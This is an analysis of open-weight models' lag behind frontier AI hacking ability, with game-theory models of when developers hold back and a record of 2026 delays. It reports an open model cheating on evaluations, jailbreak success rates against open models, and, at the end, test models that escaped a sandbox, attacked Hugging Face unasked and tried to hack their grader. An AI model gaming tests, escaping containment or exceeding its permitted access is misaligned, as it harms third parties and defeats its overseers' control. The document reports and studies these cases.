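Some of the spread in lag estimates comes from the choice of tasks. AISI put GLM-5.2's lag at four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks. The lag in hacking can also be longer or shorter than the lag in general ability. Epoch found it longer, but CAISI found it shorter for GLM-5.2, whose general ability matched that of a closed model from six months earlier. An estimate of the general lag, such as Raschka's, is therefore a poor guide to when outsiders will match frontier hacking ability.

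The measured lag also depends on the age of the test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is the product of a particular era and that using one set of benchmarks for all models is a mistake. For example, in CAISI's results, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but on a set of school olympiad problems Mythos Preview scored 99.5% and GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%. The olympiad scores alone would show hardly any lag.

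Public benchmarks also seem to overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same factor applied to Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month general lag, the real lag would be seven or eight months. Epoch suggests that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to the published tests. Other errors can make the gap look too large. Companies that host open models may run them in degraded form, and AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimated what open models can do.

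Finally, the researchers time the lag differently. AISI counts from one release date to another. Epoch's general figure averages the lag over every day, including the weeks when no open developer releases anything and the lag grows by a day each day. Both can count only models that someone has tested. Closed developers sometimes keep their strongest models private, so a capability may exist for months before the measured lag begins. The full lag is then longer than the measured one, but the extra months help defenders only if the developer lets them use the model.

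### How far ahead was Mythos?

A sudden jump by one member could lengthen the lag, and Mythos Preview looked like such a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and compared new models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about three months ahead.

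Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal. Epoch attributes that view partly to testers who had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The seven months apply mainly to exploitation, turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on discovery is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing was also paying for extensive searching at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms in general and was better at judging which flaws were serious.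 Outsiders therefore probably had less catching up to do in discovery.

Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of trend, so the trend would have reached its score in about November 2026. If outsiders stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. If they instead stayed four to seven months behind the leader's actual performance, they would do so between August and November 2026. The jump gives extra time only if outsiders can't make a similar one.

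### Which outsiders have caught up?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, the first strong outside candidate to match the frontier, fell short. The British and American institutes jointly tested it in July 2026, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the frontier. On ExploitBench, it never reached the top milestone of running arbitrary code, which the best models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

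GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu thought the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) then showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

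Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on what counts as a match. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and had predicted this development, but the Firefox experiment supports them on the main point, that GLM-5.3 can build a complete exploit by itself. Barry's figure of a six to seven month lag suggests that it still did so less well than Mythos Preview, because counting back from GLM-5.3's August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

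GLM-5.3's high scores also need careful interpretation, because a benchmark that checks only the final answer doesn't distinguish skill from cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. A real attacker may not care whether the model cheats, provided that the shortcut also works outside the test.

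The Kimi K3.1 Pro result is stronger because the networks were harder and Claude Mythos 5 attacked the same ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same agent software and hacking tools, without internet access. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot had released it. The first network, "Doing Life", had basic protections that "The Last Ones" lacked, including real-time antivirus software on every machine.

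AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi finished the attack on that network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, so that test doesn't show which is better either. The test covered attacks on networks, whereas Mythos Preview's lead had been clearest in building exploits for particular flaws.

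Even so, an open-weight model reached roughly the Mythos level about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is at the early end of the possible dates and close to Alex Stamos's April guess of six months for finding bugs. The jump seems to have delayed outsiders only a little, but it raised the level they reached when they caught up. Consistent with this, AISI reports that the gap "has broadly held" while openly available models have improved at hacking. Members still have a lead, since Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

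### Meta, SpaceXAI and other closed outsiders

Some outsiders are closer to the frontier than any open-weight developer. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 as an online service, without publishing the weights. It scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's general index, almost the same as Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier.

Muse Spark lagged further behind in hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of Mythos includes scores on CyScenarioBench, a test by Irregular in which a model must complete an attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, and Muse Spark completed none. A score of zero can't be converted into months of lag, because it doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored zero, so a developer can be strong in general and still weak at this kind of work.

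The comparison is less complete for SpaceXAI, which is outside Glasswing and the Paris Call. Its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the general index in July 2025, slightly above OpenAI's o3 from that April, so the company has been able to reach the frontier. But Epoch's review gives no CyScenarioBench score for a Grok model.

The leading closed developers are now so close in capability that if one left a coordination arrangement, the others could immediately lose any lead over it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

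An outside company that keeps its weights private can restrict its model, so attackers may get the capability later than the company does, or not at all. When an open-weight developer publishes its weights, attackers get the capability the same day.

### The same ability without the safeguards

A closed developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests and also run separate programs that read the conversation and block what the model should have refused. Someone who downloads an open model's weights gets only the trained refusals, and can remove them.

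SaferAI, a non-profit, compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it.

However, in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building exploits without stating a malicious purpose. The wording of the requests evidently accounted for much of the difference, and attackers can choose how to word theirs.

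Later open models did little better. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, so the comparison deserves some suspicion, but AISI had similar results with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused nothing, that AISI didn't need to jailbreak it, and that each successful attack cost about $42.

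Closed models can be jailbroken too. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of those models can patch them for every user at once, which Zhipu and Moonshot can't do for copies people have already downloaded.

The published lags don't account for safeguards, because CAISI and AISI switch off the outer layer of protection on American models to measure their full ability. Most attackers don't get that version. For a criminal who can't access Mythos and whose requests Claude refuses, Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the best hacking model available, even though it only matches the closed frontier of June 2026. The same criminal would gain very little if an outside firm matched Mythos but kept its model closed, with safeguards that worked.

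### What lengthens or shortens the lag

The members have an advantage in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. More computing power lets a developer train larger models and run more experiments, and export controls on chips are meant to preserve that advantage.

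GLM-5.3 suggests that an outsider with an adequate base model can quickly improve at hacking without first building a larger model. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, which came out about two months earlier, and that every improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a finished base model practises tasks and learns from feedback. Zhipu also reports that hacking ability grew faster than it expected and that scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. Hacking suits this kind of practice because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works.

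Published research also helps outsiders. For example, ExploitBench is public, so any developer can use its tasks to see where a model fails. A developer may also train a model for a public test, which is one reason to distrust a high score on it.

Distillation from members' models should shorten the lag too, but perhaps less in hacking than in other areas. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason Kimi K3 did well on ordinary benchmarks and badly at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include few good exploits to train on. If this hypothesis is right, members' safeguards protect their lead as well as the public. Any protection of their lead was brief, though, since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after Kimi K3.

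## When would a profit-seeking developer hold back although a rival may not?

A developer that holds a model back loses sales and part of its lead, and it may gain little safety if outsiders catch up within months. A firm that cares only about profit would still hold back if its restraint kept enough other firms restrained to make up for these losses. It would also hold back if it stood to lose so much from a disaster that slowing down was more profitable. Researchers have modelled both cases, some of them with AI developers in mind.

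### How many firms would join?

Suppose eight firms can each hold back a dangerous model. Each time one does, every firm gains 1, because an attack that would scare off customers and bring harsh regulation to the whole industry becomes less likely. The firm that holds back also loses 3.5 in sales. A firm that held back alone would therefore lose 2.5 overall, so none does. If all eight held back, each would gain 8 − 3.5 = 4.5.

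Now suppose some of the firms form a coalition and do whatever is best for its members as a group. In a four-firm coalition, when one member holds back, the members together gain 4 and lose 3.5, so they choose to hold back. In a three-firm coalition, they would gain only 3, so they wouldn't hold back.

| Firms in the coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
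| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 8 | 4.5 | – |

A coalition of five is unstable because a member gets 1.5 by staying and 4 by leaving, as the other four would keep holding back. A coalition of four is stable because if one member left, the other three would stop holding back and the leaver would get nothing. Outsiders have no reason to join, since they would then get 1.5 instead of 4. So four firms hold back and the other four free-ride. Together the eight firms get 18, half of the 36 they could have had, and each outsider gets eight times as much as each member.

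This reasoning comes from the theory of self-enforcing agreements, which *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied to treaties that no third party can enforce. The size of the stable coalition depends on the problem. According to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, the basic treaty model never yields more than three signatories if every country still emits something. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but found that even three can be too many for some problems, while 200 can be few enough for others.

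The coalition shrinks when restraint costs less. If holding back cost 1.5 instead of 3.5, two members would be enough for the coalition to continue, so a third could leave without consequence, and the eight firms would get only a quarter of the possible gain. If it cost 7.5, all eight would have to take part, and they would, but they would gain very little. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often harder to achieve when the gains from it are largest. Deterring free riders then takes a heavy penalty, which usually hurts whoever imposes it, so the threat isn't credible.

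The coalition of four has the same weakness. It holds only if each member believes that the other three would release their models if it left. A company that has told the public its model is too dangerous to release would find it hard to release that model in retaliation. Sincere caution therefore makes it safer for a competitor to leave.

Barrett also distinguishes taking part in a treaty from complying with it. A country that withdraws no longer has to comply, so the hard part is keeping members from leaving. An agreement strong enough to do that can also deter cheating. AI developers' pledges are likewise voluntary, although a government could enforce an agreement among firms in its own country.

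Real treaties attract more members than the theory predicts. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, notes that the average environmental treaty has 25 members and offers an explanation. If a country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to come back. Under a short agreement they invest little in clean technology, because a country with more of it will have to make deeper cuts in the next round. The low investment also hurts the country that stayed out, which gives it a reason to join. This explanation works only for agreements that fix emissions and leave investment to each member. In Harstad's model, very few countries join a treaty that fixes both.

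### Restraint that works only if everyone joins

Partial restraint may achieve nothing if a single public release would give every criminal a hacking tool, as in the weakest-link problem. Suppose holding back still costs each firm 3.5, but brings it 5 if all eight firms do it and nothing otherwise. If the other seven hold back, the eighth gains 1.5 by joining them. If even one of the others doesn't, a firm that holds back loses 3.5. Full restraint and no restraint are therefore both stable. A firm can no longer gain by free riding, because the benefit disappears if it stops holding back.

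However, a firm should hold back only if it sees at least a 70% chance (3.5 divided by 5) that all seven others will too. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to be about 95% sure of each one. If even one developer is determined to publish, full restraint is impossible, and the other seven earn the most by releasing too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange with the heads of two leading developers at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether Google DeepMind would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

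Research on climate treaties suggests that cooperating to avoid a catastrophe is easy if everyone knows the threshold that triggers it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports an experiment in which the fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation virtually certain. When the subjects didn't know where the threshold was, the incentive to free-ride returned. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, reached a similar conclusion in theory, and found that uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity makes no difference. AI developers don't know where their threshold lies, so each can persuade itself that one more release will probably be fine. Agreeing on a test score as the limit wouldn't solve this, because every firm would know that the real danger might begin well above it.

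### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

These models treat restraint as a yes-or-no decision, but developers can also slow down, watch each other and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, which is below full speed. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, and for hacking it can naturally be read as the level of attack that defenders can cope with. There is no danger while the frontier, the better of the two firms' models, is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the rate at which disasters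 occur (the hazard) rises or stays the same as the frontier moves further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The firm maximises

**V = ∫ e^(−rt) · S(t) · e^(αA − βB) dt**

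where r is the discount rate and S(t) is the probability that no disaster has happened by time t. Development itself costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is to stay in business.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of plans that neither firm could improve on by changing its own plan alone. They compare always racing with a pacing plan. Under the pacing plan, firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g, and if one pulls ahead, the other races until it has caught up. For a hazard λ, their main theorem gives three regions:

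- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two firms that start level at the threshold pacing forever.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

When the hazard varies with distance, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

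An example shows where the lower limit comes from. Suppose time is measured in years, with g = 0.5, r = 0.3, α = 0.4 and β = 0.2. If both firms pace from a tie at the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1 a year without any risk, so permanent pacing is worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times current annual profits. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year, but the firms face a hazard λ of losing everything, so racing is worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.2 + λ). Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when λ is 0.1 or more, which is a chance of disaster of at least about 9.5% a year. With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't affect this limit because it enters both denominators in the same way.

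Both firms may prefer joint pacing to joint racing and still fail to get it, because pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm would gain by switching to racing alone. The theorem shows that pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard of 0.1. Below that, a firm can race from the tie and get at least the joint-racing value whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to keep a promise to pace. But racing also remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2.

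Between 0.1 and 0.2, two firms that would both rather pace can get stuck in a race. A firm that slows down alone gets a short safe period, loses its lead and ends up in the same race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that tries this gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep a profit-maximiser racing. Above 0.2, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, because the safe period is worth more than the lead it gives up.

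Faster progress on safety makes pacing more attractive because firms give up less growth. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two limits in the worked case would fall from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.04 and 0.08.

Whether pacing is profitable depends heavily on where the firms start, and delay can make it unprofitable. If they are level but already past the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. With a hazard of 0.15, waiting beats racing only if it takes less than about a year; with a hazard of 0.25, the limit is about two years. If the wait is longer, both firms race even in the region that favours pacing.

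The model makes cooperation easier by assuming that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. The climate results suggest that this knowledge is a large part of what makes agreement possible.

### What hidden progress does

Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their analysis by assuming each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the new model goes on sale. This lag lets a firm break the agreement, develop at full speed and build a lead before its rival notices. The rival then races too but never catches up.

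The table applies their formula to the worked case. Pacing is always worth 5.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Equilibria if progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | Racing | None |
| 0.11 | 4.8 | Racing and pacing | 6 months |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | Racing and pacing | 13 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing | 3 years |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | Pacing | Any |

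The inputs are invented, so the exact months mean little. But transparency matters most when firms are only slightly better off pacing, because even a small secret lead can then tempt them to race. Transparency cannot make pacing profitable if the danger is very low, and firms will pace without it if the danger is very high. With a lag, joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of danger, under the less demanding definition of equilibrium used in this part of the paper.

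Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit, work inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators this kind of access in September. Their model probably understates the benefit, because it assumes that an unreleased AI system poses no danger, when in fact thieves can steal its weights.

### Doubts about the other firm

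The analysis so far has assumed that each firm is sure its rival is a sensible profit-maximiser. In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption. They also use a simpler set-up, in which two firms advance at the same speed until each permanently stops. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would risk more than it would gain from further progress, even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there therefore knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The argument extends to more than two firms, as long as all of them are rational and know that the others are, so a larger number of competitors doesn't by itself prevent restraint.

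A firm may not hold back if its rival would be slow to learn that it had stopped. Until the rival finds out, the firm loses ground and remains exposed to disaster. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, which it never is when the firms observe each other perfectly.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

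Faster news of a rival's decision to stop doesn't always make stopping easier. A firm that would hear quickly loses little by racing on until it has confirmation, but if both firms wait, neither stops. If news is very fast, stopping first becomes attractive, because a rational rival will follow almost immediately. In one of the paper's examples, a firm gives its rival an 8% chance of being rational. If the model's time is counted in years, the two can agree to stop together when news takes more than 2.3 years on average. They can't when it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, but below seven months stopping becomes possible again. If the chance of a rational rival is under about 5%, no speed of news makes it worth stopping first. Such low levels of trust are enough only because the example assumes an extreme risk, a 63% chance of disaster for every year of development.

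Clark, in *Import AI 468*, summarized the lesson as "trust, but verify" and compared it with nuclear arms control. That is sound but incomplete, because moderately fast verification can be worse than slow verification. A yearly audit might let each developer wait for the other's results, while continuous monitoring would let a developer show within days that it had stopped.

### Can knowing more make the race worse?

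An older model leads to a more pessimistic conclusion about information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random, from 0 up to some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

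With the maximum capability set at 2 and enmity at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability have little to gain by cutting safety, since each already expects to win half the time and would only make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to do so. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how close the second team is, because the leader cuts safety just far enough that the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

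In the model, teams are always safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own. But if enmity is low and capability matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Reducing enmity always helps, and halving it cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

The models disagree mainly because their firms use information differently. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do, so they learn from a rival's capability only how hard they have to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so they can respond when they see a rival speed up, which makes speeding up less attractive. The prize also differs, because one team takes everything in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's keep earning as long as no disaster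 happens.

AI developers release successive systems and watch each other's releases, so the newer theoretical model seems to describe 2026 better. The older one becomes more relevant if a developer believes that the next AI system will settle the contest, because it then has no reason to worry about rivals' later responses. The two results also suggest a form of disclosure that neither paper proposes, in which an evaluator confirms that each firm is keeping to the agreed pace without publishing how close the firms are to one another.

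### A third firm that never slows down

Models with two firms leave out the firm that stays outside any agreement. The following is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, not a result they prove. Suppose a third firm, level with the other two, always races. The hazard depends only on the most advanced model, and the third firm will advance the frontier at full speed whatever the others do. If the other two slow down, they lose profits without making anyone safer, so both race. Greater danger doesn't change this, even above the upper limit, where two firms on their own could have paced.

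If the third firm is behind, the leaders still control the frontier until it catches up. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier in hacking by roughly four to seven months. An outsider working at full speed would close that gap in the same four to seven months if the leaders paused completely, or in eight to 14 months if they went at half speed. It would take longer if the outsider relied on copying the leaders, because it would slow down when they did.

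The leaders might not want to use that time. In the two-firm model, if the rival always races, a leader gains from slowing down only when the hazard is above the upper limit. That limit is 0.2 a year in the worked case, compared with 0.1 when the rival is willing to pace too. So profit alone can still justify temporary restraint when an outsider can't be persuaded to slow down, but the danger has to be about twice as great. The factor of two comes from the invented values of α and β, and it would be larger if a rival's progress took away more of a firm's profits.

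*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports a less drastic result from a model with three labs, because each lab adds its own share of the danger. The labs divide their computing power between customers, safety and research. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, the other two reduce research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. One lab slowing alone therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

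In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule wouldn't hold. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while the common rule requires a cut of only 0.25 points. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize for being ahead, and the rest from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can hold without enforcement, partly because firms can react to a breach. Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't respond if another lab breaks its pledge.

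Gan takes the 75% risk from a published scenario and sets how intensely the labs compete so that they spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows what would happen in such a race, but it doesn't prove that developers are in one. When Gan lowers the assumed risk to 25%, a racing lab accepts a month's delay in return for cutting the risk by 1.7 points instead of 8.3.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every advance at once, since none could then get ahead. This doesn't clearly support open-weight outsiders, because real releases come late and leave much of the research private. The model also defines catastrophe as a failure or loss of control of the AI itself, whereas with offensive capabilities, publication can itself cause the harm.

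It therefore matters whether risks add up across developers or depend only on the most advanced one. Accidents inside laboratories probably add up, so each lab that slows down removes some of the danger. Once a hacking model is public, however, another developer's caution does little to protect its victims. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is closer to the hacking case, except that there the most advanced model matters only if attackers can obtain it.

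### A firm that would survive the disaster

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers assume that a disaster ends every firm's profits. Suppose instead that one of the two firms would escape it. That firm faces no hazard, so in the worked case racing together is worth 10 times its current profits and pacing together only 5 times. The other firm can't deter it by threatening to race, because it would rather both race than both pace. The other firm therefore faces a rival that always races, and has to race as well if the two are level. This is also an inference, and it holds however great the danger is.

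With hacking, most developers probably fall between these extremes, since a cyberattack mostly harms the people whose systems it hits. Suppose each major attack carried out with the firms' models permanently cut their profits by 10%. In the worked case, racing would have to cause about one such attack a year for pacing to be worth as much to the firms. At one attack every two years, racing would be worth 6.7 times current profits and pacing 5 times, so firms that cared only about profit would keep racing, even though the victims would bear most of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account.

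## Have developers held back in practice, and why do others refuse?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held back a model or slowed its development without waiting for competitors to do the same. The delays of known length ranged from two weeks to about two months. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so developers could accept those delays without letting an open-weight competitor overtake them.

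### The delays of 2026

In April, Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, a model it had already finished. About two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls Fable 5 the first public model in the Mythos class. The Commerce Department, not Anthropic, decided to cut off access three days after the launch.

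OpenAI went further and slowed development. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "Critical" hacking ability. The term comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

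- find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", but it paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required the slowdown.

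A second set of pauses followed an accident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the newest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones, and gave no end date. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

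Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's delay of Astra may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over hacking. The slowdown was short. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 September OpenAI was preparing a broad release, while reserving the strongest hacking functions for a limited group of testers. By October, GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place in Epoch AI's ranking.

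Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months, but this case is harder to assess because Zuckerberg mentioned the delay only afterward, in September. Meta may have spent some of that time on testing it would have done anyway.

In the latest delay, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would take six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards on its newest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic is postponing the public release and limiting use by its own employees. Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. Developers increasingly use existing models to help build new ones, so limits on internal use can also slow research.

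| Developer and model | Announced | Length | What the developer limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | April | About two months, until Fable 5 | Public release |
| OpenAI, Astra | 7 August | Until each activity met the new security rules | Training, testing and public release |
| OpenAI, newest models meant for release | 18 August | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | 18 August | No end date | Reinforcement learning |
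| Meta, Muse agent | September, after the fact | "Several months" | Public release |
| Anthropic, newest model | 30 November | Six weeks, possibly longer | Internal use and public release |

None of these delays depended on what a rival did. OpenAI and Anthropic each planned to wait until it was satisfied with its own safeguards. In a post quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Johnson reads Amodei's November essay as a hint that Anthropic won't stand by while competitors pass it, but in the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei writes only that Anthropic wants to set an example and let market forces spread it.

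OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from holding back, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed and finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own expense and sometimes doesn't. Self-interest could also explain much of the record. A model that breaks into other companies' systems can bring its developer lawsuits and drive away customers, so a short delay to prevent that may pay for itself.

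The separate decisions looked almost like coordination to some observers. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the industry in August to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler admitted that the analogy was imperfect because the developers had no formal agreement. The analogy also left out developers who kept going, such as Zhipu, which released GLM-5.3 that month.

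### Break-ins during tests

The Hugging Face attack involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased one. ABC News reports that they got out of a closed test onto the open internet and targeted Hugging Face because it might have models and data that would help them complete the test. Nobody had asked them to attack it. According to Amodei, the agents worked as a swarm and also tried to hack the program grading them.

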